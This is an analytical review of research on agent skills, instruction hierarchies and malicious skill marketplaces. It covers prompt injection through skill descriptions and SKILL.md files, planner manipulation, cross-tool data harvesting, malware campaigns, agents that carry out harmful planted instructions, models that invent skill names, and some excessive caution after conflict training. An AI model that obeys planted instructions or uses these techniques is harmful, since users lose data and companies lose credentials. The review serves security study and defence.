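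Order was the most consistent cue, but its effect depended on whether the conflicting instructions were in the same message. When they were, every model usually followed the earlier one. When they were in separate messages, Qwen 3 favoured the later one, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, was nearly even. Only gpt-oss followed a policy in the system message in most conflicts. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by role, which is a plausible cause, but the family has only two models and uses a different chat format. Also, when replies in which the model took no action are counted, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the policy only 35% of the time.

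The system role could even be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy first, either in the real system message or in a user message labeled as the operator's. The system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. One possible reason is that these chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. The disadvantage disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

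Researchers have not settled whether models favour the earlier or the later of two conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models more often follow the later of two conflicting requirements in one request, though it used older models and longer requests. In the experiment that loaded pairs of skills into the system prompt, the favoured position varied by model. Anyone deploying an agent would have to test their own model to know whether it favours the first or the second skill.

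Claims within the text also affect which instruction a model obeys. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 or earlier on contradictory formatting rules. The models followed 75 to 91% of the rules in isolation. When a system message and a user message conflicted, they obeyed the system rule in only 10 to 46% of replies on average. The study then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. Other versions attributed the rules to a *Nature* paper and a blog, or to 90% of experts and a minority.

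Among replies that obeyed exactly one rule, GPT-4o mini followed the system rule 47.5% of the time, the CEO's rule 70.0% and the expert majority's 77.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 23.6%, 32.4% and 62.0%. Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more than formal roles do. But they swapped which rule had the higher-status source, so a model that ignored status should score about 50%. Claude therefore did not defer to the CEO, and only the expert majority clearly influenced all three models tested. The researchers also did not test a CEO's rule directly against a system message. The result still matters for skills, because any skill author can write that most companies send invoices without review, and the model has no way to check.

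### Why a tag may not be enough

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that low-ranked text can gain authority because a model infers who is speaking partly from how the text sounds, and this impression can override the role tag. To test this, they put the same passages of web text under five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect.

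When real user messages were tagged as tool output, a classifier still gave a probability of 76 to 88% across four open models that the text came from the user. Internally, the models represented text that sounded like a user in much the same way as text with a user tag.

This measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In one test, 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file used the same command with varying surrounding text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. In another test, rewording text that imitated a trusted role, so that it kept its argument but lost its style, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence that style is a cause. The internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism remains unconfirmed in the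 largest models.

If Ye and colleagues are right, a model would give a SKILL.md file with a tool tag more authority than the hierarchy allows, whether the skill is honest or malicious, because the file sounds like instructions from someone in charge.

They also argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks. Two existing training sets contained conflicts involving constraints, such as a limit on length, but none between two whole tasks. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) created 9,544 examples in which the system and user messages each tell the model to process the other. For instance, the system message may tell the model to wrap the user's message in a marker, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's instruction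 without carrying it out.

Conflict resistance is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. Across four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, training raised it by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by +1.7 and −1.1 points, respectively. In one test, a repository's README file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, while the trained model summarised the repository and asked first.

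Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the training, so the objection about familiar attacks still applies to these gains. In a few cases the trained models also did better with a conflict than without one, which is a sign of excessive caution. A model that learns to treat lower-ranked instructions as material to process should resist a command in an invoice, but it might also process a skill's instructions as text instead of following them. Every training example has a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction, so the training doesn't teach the model what to do when two instructions of equal rank conflict.

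### The cost of asking

When the ranking doesn't determine which instruction to obey, the agent could ask the user. Models rarely do this unprompted, even when they can detect the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, when asked directly whether a request contained a conflict. But when He and colleagues gave it requests with one or two conflicts and didn't ask about them, it mentioned the conflicts in only 45% of cases and asked for clarification in 36%. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Laddha and colleagues found that when models chose between two instructions, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies.

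Prompting models to ask for clarification when instructions conflict works, but it also makes them ask when there is no conflict. He et al. added an instruction to look for conflicts and request clarification, then compared requests with one conflict to requests with none.

| Model | Asked when there was a conflict | Asked when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 53% |
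| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | 22% |

If one request in ten contained a conflict, about four in five of GPT-4o's questions would be unnecessary. Users who see that many false alarms may start approving without reading. These are old models, and newer ones may be better at telling which requests contain a conflict, but a general instruction to ask about conflicts still needs testing on ordinary requests.

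### The two mailers again

Suppose the invoice agent has opened both mailers, the company's first. One requires a draft and the other requires sending at once. If both files arrived as tool results, the hierarchy does not rank one above the other. Results for one-line instructions suggest that a Qwen 3 model would tend to follow the collection's mailer because it came later, and that gpt-oss could follow either. If the harness joined both files into one message, both model families would tend to follow the company's. These are guesses, since real skill files are much longer than one line, but neither tendency depends on what the company wants.

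The user can try to resolve the conflict by adding "save it as a draft" to the request, since user text outranks tool text. But when gpt-oss-120b chose between the user and a tool result, it followed the user only 69% of the time. The company could instead put its rule in the system or developer message. On gpt-oss, moving a developer message from before the competing instruction to after it raised the developer message's win rate by 12 to 20 percentage points, to 88%. Models that favour recent messages are also more likely to follow any other later text, including a command planted in an invoice.

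The harness could also tag the company's mailer as priority 1 and the collection's as priority 2. Models handle two levels far more easily than twelve, but none of the models Laddha and colleagues tested reliably kept even two levels in order in 95% of usable replies. Someone must also decide that the company's skill deserves the higher priority, and Zhang and colleagues take that decision as given.

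It makes most sense for the agent to ask the user just before sending the email, because it can't recall a sent message. It could save a draft, report that the two mailers' instructions conflict, and let the user choose. A plan-then-act agent could ask before its first step, but only if it reads both files before it writes the plan.

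## How do malicious instructions from a skill get into the plan?

Suppose the invoice agent also has a skill whose author, unlike the two mailers' authors, means harm and wants copies of the company's documents. That author controls several pieces of text that the agent reads at different times, from the skill's description to the results it passes on. Text that the agent reads early can influence more of the plan, because the planner has decided less of it by then.

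### Winning the selection

An agent with a few dozen skills can list them all in the system prompt, but one with a much larger library may first run a search that narrows the list to a few candidates for the planner to choose from. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) attacked both the search and the planner's choice. They collected 327 public skills covering 15 kinds of work, with at least 20 of each kind, so that a malicious skill always competed with similar ones.

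The search turned each request and each skill's text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and returned the five skills closest to the request. Over 440 requests, stuffing a malicious skill's description with keywords put it among the five 46.6% of the time. Descriptions that stayed naturally on topic raised this to 61.1%, and publishing 15 near-copies of one malicious skill raised it to 93.2%. The copies then took up nearly three of the five places on average. Because the search ranks skills by similarity alone, none of these attacks has to persuade a model.

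In the second step, the planner received a request and five candidate skills, and chose one based on their descriptions and declared permissions. It did not see what the skills would actually do. The table shows the share of requests for which it chose the malicious skill.

| What the attacker did | Malicious skill chosen |
|---|---|
| Added a fake recommendation, such as a claim that the skill is official | 45.64% |
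| Promised harmless local processing while requesting network access | 27.27% |
| Concealed the sensitive permissions that the skill needs | 11.36% |
| Wrote an ordinary description and put the harm in the workflow | 9.88% |
| Put instructions to the planner in the description (prompt injection) | 4.69% |

A planner that chose at random would pick the malicious skill 20% of the time. The ordinary description is probably a better baseline, since it shows how often a malicious skill wins with no persuasion at all. Compared with that, a fake recommendation more than quadrupled the attacker's chances, and an outright instruction halved them. Badhe and Tiwari take the low figure for instructions as a sign that current models already resist direct commands. A claim of quality is not a command, and the planner has no means of checking it. (Cleaning up the descriptions before the planner reads them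 lowers all five rates.)

It is unclear which planner these rates describe, because the paper's set-up names Gemini 3.1 Pro but its results section names Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much older model. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the ranking of the attacks, which is plausible for either model because it agrees with the finding by Geng and colleagues that claiming the support of most experts could sway models.

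### Changing the plan without being chosen

A malicious skill can affect the plan even if the planner never selects it, because its description is in the planner's context anyway. The best evidence for this comes from multi-agent systems, in which a planner divides a task among several worker agents. The planner knows each worker only through a description that the worker's provider wrote. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, write the plan as

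π = *p*(*x*, *D*),

where *x* is the user's request and *D* is the set of all the workers' descriptions. An attacker who controls one description in *D* can in principle change any part of π, including the parts that concern other workers. They break the plan down as π = (*S*, *E*, *g*, *U*), where *S* is the set of subtasks, *E* records which subtasks depend on which, *g* assigns each subtask to a worker, and *U* contains the instructions that go with each subtask.

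The experiment used seven workers, built with the AutoGen framework, and tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that require web pages, documents and other files. The researchers altered only the database worker's description, leaving the worker itself and the rest of the system unchanged. They kept the description's accurate account of what the worker does and added text arguing for a particular way of organising the work. They tried eight such additions.

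| What the added text favoured | Part of the plan | Change in the plan | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | | | 84.3% |
| Splitting work into small pieces | *S* | Subtasks per task: 2.0 to 6.3 | 68.6% |
| Keeping work in one piece | *S* | Subtasks per task: 2.0 to 1.0 | 72.5% |
| Repeated checking | *S* and *E* | Subtasks that only verify: 4.7% to 48.5% | 56.9% |
| Using the command-line worker | *g* | Its participation: 1.9% to 13.2% | 72.5% |
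| Avoiding the web worker | *g* | Its participation: 60.4% to 3.8% | 37.3% |
| Exhaustive effort | *U* | Subtasks with excessive demands: 39.6% to 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Leaving out intermediate results | *U* | Missing requests for results: 19.6% to 55.6% | 72.5% |
| Relying on prior assumptions | *U* | Vague points settled too early: 10.4% to 18.6% | 74.5% |

One task asked for the difference in the number of layers between two models. Without the added text, the planner had the web worker look up each number and a reasoning worker compare them. When the added text discouraged using the web worker, the planner gave the whole job to the reasoning worker, which could not look anything up. The added text was in the description of the database worker, which had no part in the plan, so monitoring that worker's actions would have revealed nothing.

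Token use would not have been a reliable warning either. Repeated checking more than doubled it, but steering work away from the web worker cut it by 87%, because the system skipped the research it needed to do.

The attack also worked in OWL, another multi-agent system, where the web worker's participation fell from 62.75% to 24.00% and the share of tasks passed fell from 68.63% to 46.00%. In the AutoGen system, the researchers repeated three of the attacks with six planning models, and every model's plans shifted in the intended direction. The pass rates are all consistent with a set of about 50 tasks, so the smallest drops in the table amount to only five or six tasks. The loss of nearly half the tasks when the planner avoided the web worker is much too large to be explained by the small task set.

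Yu and colleagues tested workers rather than skills, but skill descriptions reach the planner in much the same way, and their 1,024-character limit leaves room for a few sentences of planning advice. A reviewer might not find such advice odd. In each of the three public marketplaces the researchers sampled, at least 23% of agent descriptions contained material other than what the agent does, what it needs, what it returns and when to use it. In the invoice task, the description of a currency-conversion skill could include a remark that PDF extraction is unreliable and best avoided. The planner might then skip the invoice reader and estimate the totals, without ever opening the currency skill.

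### Instructions inside SKILL.md

An attacker can put whole procedures in SKILL.md, which the model reads when it opens the file. Most defences against indirect injection assume that incoming content shouldn't contain instructions. Some mark outside text with special delimiters. Others train the model to ignore instructions in sections labelled as data, or run a detector that searches tool results for commands. But a filter can't remove every instruction from SKILL.md without removing the skill itself, and if it lets instructions through, the attacker's get through too.

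The defender has to decide which instructions are harmful, and the skill file may not contain enough information to do so. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation skill that tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. This is sensible housekeeping if the company runs the server, but the same instruction lets the skill's author steal the company's documents if the author runs it.

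Their benchmark has 23 skills and two kinds of planted instruction. The 30 obvious instructions are for actions no user would want, such as deleting all the user's files or sending phishing emails to every contact. One of them, in a list of good practices for Python projects, is presented as a data-security procedure but encrypts the user's documents and deletes the originals. The other 41 instructions are contextual, like the backup, and are harmful or legitimate depending on what the organisation allows. The researchers combined the instructions with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

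The tests ran in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, each in an isolated container that recorded every shell command. A separate model then used the record and the resulting files to judge whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the planted instruction.

For the contextual cases, the researchers also varied what the agent knew about its organisation's rules. The agent had either no relevant policy, a policy in its standing instructions that authorised the action (for instance, by approving backups to that server), or a policy that forbade it. Carrying out the instruction is right under the authorising policy and clearly wrong under the forbidding one. With no policy, the case is ambiguous, although an agent should arguably be careful. The table shows how often each model carried out the planted instruction. A dash means the paper reports no single-run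 figure for that model.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% |
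| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |

The obvious column is the most worrying, because no policy could excuse those actions. Of the eight models with a reported figure, four carried out between 42% and 63% of them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68%. Users might not have noticed straight away, since the agents also finished between 65% and 96% of the users' own tasks in the contextual runs without a policy.

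An agent that understood its organisation's rules would carry out the action often when a policy authorised it and rarely when a policy banned it. No model's rate was more than 30 points higher with authorisation than with a ban. Opus 4.5 carried out the action less often when it was authorised than when it was banned, and some of its replies described the authorising policy as part of an attack. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that authorising a suspicious action made the model more suspicious. Its low rates are good for security, but they don't show that it could tell an approved backup from a theft.

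The forbidding policy lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did slightly worse with the policy than with no policy. The wording may have made the ban less effective. Both kinds of policy begin with the same introduction, which says that the actions described below may seem ambiguous but are necessary, and this is confusing when the policy forbids those actions.

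The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the problem. For contextual instructions without a policy, the text gives a range of 41 to 79%, while the full results table gives 8.6 to 67.6%. All eleven models now have successors, so the rates apply to agents of early 2026. However, the planted instructions were simple and not tuned to a particular model, so an attacker with time to experiment could probably do better.

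Researchers placed each of 36 obvious instructions at five different lines in the same skill file, and two-thirds of the instructions worked at least once on Sonnet 4.5. Five attempts are more likely to produce a success than one, but position also seemed to matter, while changing the user's task made no significant difference. This favours the attacker, who can choose the position before publishing the skill but cannot choose the user's request.

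In a further test, the attacker could write one sentence in the skill's description as well as an instruction in SKILL.md. Averaged over three models, the rate without a policy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. With the forbidding policy, it rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, close to the 46.8% for agents with neither a policy nor an altered description. The researchers attribute this to the description establishing the harmful action as part of the skill's normal work before the model takes the warning into account, but they did not test that explanation separately.

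### Scripts, bundled files and fetched pages

A skill can put its harmful commands in a bundled script with a reassuring name, and SKILL.md can tell the agent to run it. In SKILL-INJECT, agents carried out 71.8% of contextual attacks that used a script, compared with 53.8% of those in plain text. For obvious attacks, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases the model ran the script without looking inside it first, so it could not recognise destructive commands even if it had learned to.

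Reference documents and templates offer another place for instructions, and a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md will miss them.

Li and colleagues describe a gap between what users mean to approve when they install a skill and what they in effect approve. Users have in mind the actions that the skill declares in its description and header. But the format does not require the harness to limit the skill to those actions, so users in effect approve any action the agent can take, and the skill's instructions can direct the agent to take it. The approval also applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text. If the author changes SKILL.md a month later, or someone steals the author's account and changes it, the old approval still covers the new instructions.

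A skill with no malicious instructions of its own can still bring them in from elsewhere. Suppose the company's mailer tells the agent to fetch the current email template from a website, and an attacker gains control of that site. The model then receives the attacker's text right after a trusted skill has told it to read the page. A detector that looks for instructions in data could help if the page is supposed to contain only a template. It would be less useful if the page were a setup guide, since a guide also consists of instructions.

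Li and colleagues derive this route from the format's design, not from an experiment. SKILL-INJECT plants its instructions in the skill package, so its success rates don't measure how often a page fetched by a benign skill would take over an agent. A page fetched after the agent has made its first plan can add steps only if the agent can still depart from that plan.

### Results passed from one skill to the next

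Most plans feed the result of one step into the next, and an attacker can exploit that by inserting an extra step. Li, Cui and colleagues studied how this works with tools in *Les Dissonances*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, and call it cross-tool harvesting and polluting. Harvesting means collecting data that belongs to another tool's part of the task, and polluting means corrupting another tool's input or output.

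The attacker starts by choosing a popular tool and publishing a second one that appears to help with it. The agent selects tools according to

*Tᵢ* = select(*Sᵢ*, *D*),

where *Sᵢ* is its context at step *i* and *D* is the set of tool descriptions. If a description in *D* offers to prepare the popular tool's input or check its output, the agent tends to add the helper immediately before or after that tool. One real tool for financial news requires a stock symbol and not a company name. When the researchers supplied a tool that converted names to symbols, agents called it first, even though the model already knew the symbols and could have managed without it.

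A helper in this position can harvest data through its input fields. In one demonstration, a tool that offered to validate a location also had an input for the user's current address, and the agent filled it in whenever the address was in its context. The data an attacker can pollute depends on where the helper runs in the chain. One helper ran before a video search and replaced the search terms, so the legitimate search tool returned results the attacker chose. Another ran after a stock-price tool and added 10% to the prices before passing them on. These outputs have the right format and stay on the subject, so they show no obvious sign of tampering to the model or the user.

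To measure how many tools are vulnerable to this, the researchers built a program that writes a malicious helper for a given tool and tests it on an agent. They tested 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents. For each tool, they ran five requests with a helper meant to run before it and five with a helper meant to run after it. The agent used the helper at least once for 50 of the 66 tools. Harvesting succeeded at least once for 48 tools (73%) and polluting for 45 (68%). The paper's introduction gives these rates as 72% and 68% of the 50 tools, but its results table shows that they are shares of all 66.

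A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded at least once in five requests, which is a low bar. Insertion before the target was still very reliable, with a median success rate of 100% in both frameworks among the vulnerable tools. Insertion after the target was less reliable, with medians of 60% and 80%. Polluting was the least consistent, and for half of the tools vulnerable to it, it worked in at least two of five rounds. The 66 tools were also limited to those that the researchers could set up easily and for free, out of 281 they had collected, and the agents mostly ran on GPT-4o, which is an old model.

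Li, Cui and colleagues then added four existing defences to the agent and repeated the attacks on ten tools. Agents inserted the helper before its target 78% of the time without a defence and 60% to 77% of the time with one. None of the defences reduced harvesting by helpers placed before the target, and two reduced harvesting by helpers placed after it, by less than six percentage points. Ten tools are too few to rank the defences. Their small effect isn't surprising, though, because two of them examine or mark tool outputs on the assumption that an attack will consist of out-of-place commands, and the helper's output contains no commands. Attackers can also automate the search for descriptions that models are more likely to select, and can keep the harmful part out of the published package.

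Malicious tools also got into the plans of two systems with stronger designs, IsolateGPT and ACE. IsolateGPT keeps tools apart and asks the user before one tool receives another's data, but its planner reads the tool descriptions to decide on the steps. In all ten runs, it placed a malicious fare calculator directly after a legitimate ride-booking tool. ACE is more cautious and writes an abstract plan from the user's request before it considers any real tool. It then matches each abstract step to the installed tool with the most similar description. When researchers gave a malicious tool a description closer to the abstract step than the legitimate tool's was, ACE always chose the malicious tool. The attacker's description did not change the list of steps, but it determined which tool carried out one of them. Each of these tests used one scenario, so they show that the weakness exists but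 not how common it is.

An attacker could use the same approach against the invoice agent by publishing a skill for checking recipients before a message goes out. The planner could reasonably place this skill between the report formatter and the mailer, where it would receive the accountant's address and the summary. The added step would look like a precaution to anyone reading the plan.

A skill can also affect plans in later sessions. Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill that can write files can add lines to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the instruction files that many agents load when they start. In later sessions, the planner has those lines in its context before the user types a request, even if the user has stopped using the skill or uninstalled it.

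## How common are dangerous skills in public marketplaces?

In laboratory tests such as SKILL-INJECT, the malicious skill is already installed. A real user's chance of encountering one depends on how common they are in public marketplaces, and published estimates range from about one skill in 600 to one in four. Much of the gap arises because some estimates count skills with a weakness that an attacker could exploit, others count skills that a scanner flags as suspicious, and others count only skills that an investigator has confirmed are malicious. For example, an invoice reader written by an honest author still has a weakness if it downloads the latest version of a PDF library each time it runs, because someone could publish a harmful version.

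### Weak, suspicious and malicious skills

The one-in-four estimate of skills with weaknesses comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the team collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that list skills from public code repositories without requiring a security review. Removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared left 31,132. The team used pattern-matching rules and ready-made security filters to pick out candidates, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each one. By this method, 26.1% of the skills had at least one of 14 kinds of weakness. The most common involved sending data to outsiders (13.3%) and gaining more access than the job needs (11.8%).

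The researchers checked the system against 200 skills that they had labelled by hand. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% had a weakness, and it flagged 82.5% of the skills that had one. False alarms and misses roughly cancel out at these rates, so the total number flagged is more reliable than the result for any one skill. Because the model's results varied somewhat between runs, the researchers put the true share of skills with a weakness between 23% and 30%.

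The paper's definition of a weakness covers deliberate theft, careless code and practices that could become dangerous, and the system cannot distinguish between them. It flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which need to do dangerous things. It also found that 5.2% of all skills contained patterns that the paper describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested intent more directly. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Pattern matching, with GPT-5.2 reading the instructions, flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 skills, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside address.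 Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers.

| What the researchers counted | When | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| At least one weakness | December 2025 | 26.1% |
| A severe weakness | December 2025 | 5.2% |
| Flagged for a suspicious pattern | January 2026 | 4.4% |
| Suspicious behaviour when run | January 2026 | 0.8% |
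| Confirmed as malicious | January 2026 | 0.16% |

The last figure is a lower bound, possibly a very low one. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious. In that sample, 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 among the 4,130. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, but if every skill with one were malicious, the malicious share would be about 4%. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

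The share of skills rated critical varies by scanner. Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% of skills critical, according to the same paper, while *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports critical issues in 13.4%. Neither figure measures how many skill authors intend harm.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, each impersonating a different brand. Most of the 157 (110) fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. Only 16 tried to override the instructions without running outside code, but these are closest to the attacks on planning described earlier. One email skill instructed the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Another skill, which fits neither group, was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that had the agent run a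 "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. The marketplaces eventually removed all 157.

### ClawHub in early 2026

The share of malicious skills was much higher on ClawHub, the marketplace for a self-hosted assistant called OpenClaw. Neither survey covered it. The security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The documentation for 335 of them listed a prerequisite to install first, which led to malware that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

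Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. By 5 February, according to Li and colleagues, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Other estimates from that period are also high. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 planted skills, roughly 20% of the registry. These estimates probably count many of the same skills, so they corroborate one another less than they seem to. A few accounts uploading in bulk can also greatly raise the malicious share of a small registry, even when most of its authors publish nothing harmful.

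*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them used a fake prerequisite. This attack only needs the user or agent to carry out one installation step and doesn't have to influence the rest of the plan. The ClawHub numbers are therefore better evidence about ordinary malware in a new kind of package than about malicious instructions that reshape plans.

At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw responded by letting users report skills, then had VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub now approves skills that appear harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all skills daily.

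Later in February, Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reported that someone was posting malware disguised as helpful comments under popular, legitimate skills. The scanner checked only skill packages, so it didn't cover comments. In June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which delivered password-stealing software for Macs. These individual finds don't establish whether the share of malicious skills has risen or fallen since scanning began.

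### Campaigns since the summer

The largest reported campaign of 2026 took place on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. Attackers copied real skills under similar names and left the copies harmless while their install counts grew, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. They later added instructions for the agent to find login keys and cloud credentials.

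Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign through archived pages, which show the skills trending on 11 July, three weeks before Zenity noticed them on 1 August. The same attacker made another upload on 20 July, which defenders caught within an hour. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of being notified, but Li and colleagues note that copies survived in other repositories and on users' machines. The format has no way to recall a skill once someone has copied it.

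In a June test, the security company AIR Security submitted a skill that contained nothing malicious to a community repository, whose maintainers accepted it. The skill's instructions sent the agent to an outside web page, which the researchers changed after the skill had passed review. They also advertised the skill on Instagram after it was accepted. Li and colleagues report that the company gained control of more than 26,000 agents, a figure that comes from the company itself. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission, the review and the file on GitHub, but cautions that the account comes from a company that sells security products.

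AIR Security also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about one in eight, take instructions from at least one outside source that could change. This figure also counts weaknesses. Many of the linked pages are probably ordinary documentation, but their contents could change after a reviewer approves the skill.

In November, AIR Security described a campaign it called TrojanPony, in which attackers published "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a Windows trojan. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports 487 public repositories containing the malicious kit, 413 of them fake copies of tools or skills. One copy was still listed on skills.sh, with favourable results from three security scanners, three days after AIR Security published its findings. The attacker's original account was already gone, according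 to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

### From a listing to a victim

The skills in the July campaign showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, but as The Next Web points out, this isn't the number of victims. One person or automated system can install a skill many times, and attackers in other cases inflated their install counts to make a skill look trustworthy. Some people presumably installed a copy before it became malicious and never updated it. Similarly, TrojanPony's 487 repositories don't show how many computers were infected. No published figure establishes how many people lost data in either campaign.

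Marketplace surveys measure harm even less directly. They count a skill that nobody has downloaded the same as one on thousands of machines, and they leave out skills that companies keep in private repositories or colleagues send to each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues also excluded 7,353 listings whose repositories had been deleted, and they acknowledge that malicious skills were probably more common among those listings.

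An installed skill may also never enter a plan, because Yan and colleagues found that agents often open no skill at all. An unopened skill that works by giving the agent instructions does nothing unless its description alone sways the planner. But at least one of the TrojanPony skills didn't depend on a plan, because it ran its malware during installation, before the agent had any task. To learn how often malicious skills affect plans in practice, researchers would need records of which skills agents loaded and what the agents did next, but marketplaces don't have those records.

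### Skills that don't exist

Many users ask their agent to recommend a skill instead of browsing a marketplace, and the agent may invent one. For example, a user might ask for a skill that matches invoices to bank payments, and the model might answer with a plausible name that nobody has published. An attacker who finds that name by asking similar questions can publish a malicious skill under it and wait for the model to recommend it to another user.

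Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often models invent skill names. They sent 15,000 requests to 12 set-ups (four models used alone and eight agents). About a third of the requests were real questions from developer forums. The rest used descriptions of published skills, so a correct answer existed. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the registries or in any SKILL.md file on GitHub.

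Every model and agent tested invented skill names. The share of distinct names that didn't exist ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for an agent using the small model Ministral-3 8B, and averaged about 36% for both groups. The share was higher for forum questions (43.1%) than for descriptions of real skills (29.4%).

These rates count each name once and ignore requests where the model named nothing, so they don't measure a user's chance of receiving an invented name. Claude Code gave no name for 90.9% of requests, and 81 of the 234 names it did give were invented. The exact rates are also uncertain because the paper's totals conflict. The invented names in its results table add up to about 18,300 across the 12 set-ups. But the text reports 5,669 distinct names, only 410 of them shared between set-ups, and those could add up to at most 10,200.

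Searching the web first did not solve the problem. Many invented names, such as "file-system-operations", describe a real capability, so a search returns plenty of results even though no skill has that name. When asked whether a name was real, models did no better than chance.

An attacker also needs to predict which names will come up. The researchers repeated 500 requests ten times each on seven set-ups. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name for a request, its most common invention appeared in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, compared with 1.5 to 2 for open-weight models. Registering the 500 most frequent invented names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in this experiment. That probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the names came from the same requests used to measure coverage.

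To test the last step, Yuan and colleagues published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented. In an isolated environment, Claude Code recommended the name again and, when told to install it, found the researchers' repository and installed the skill. They tested one case and did not study whether real users would accept such a recommendation.

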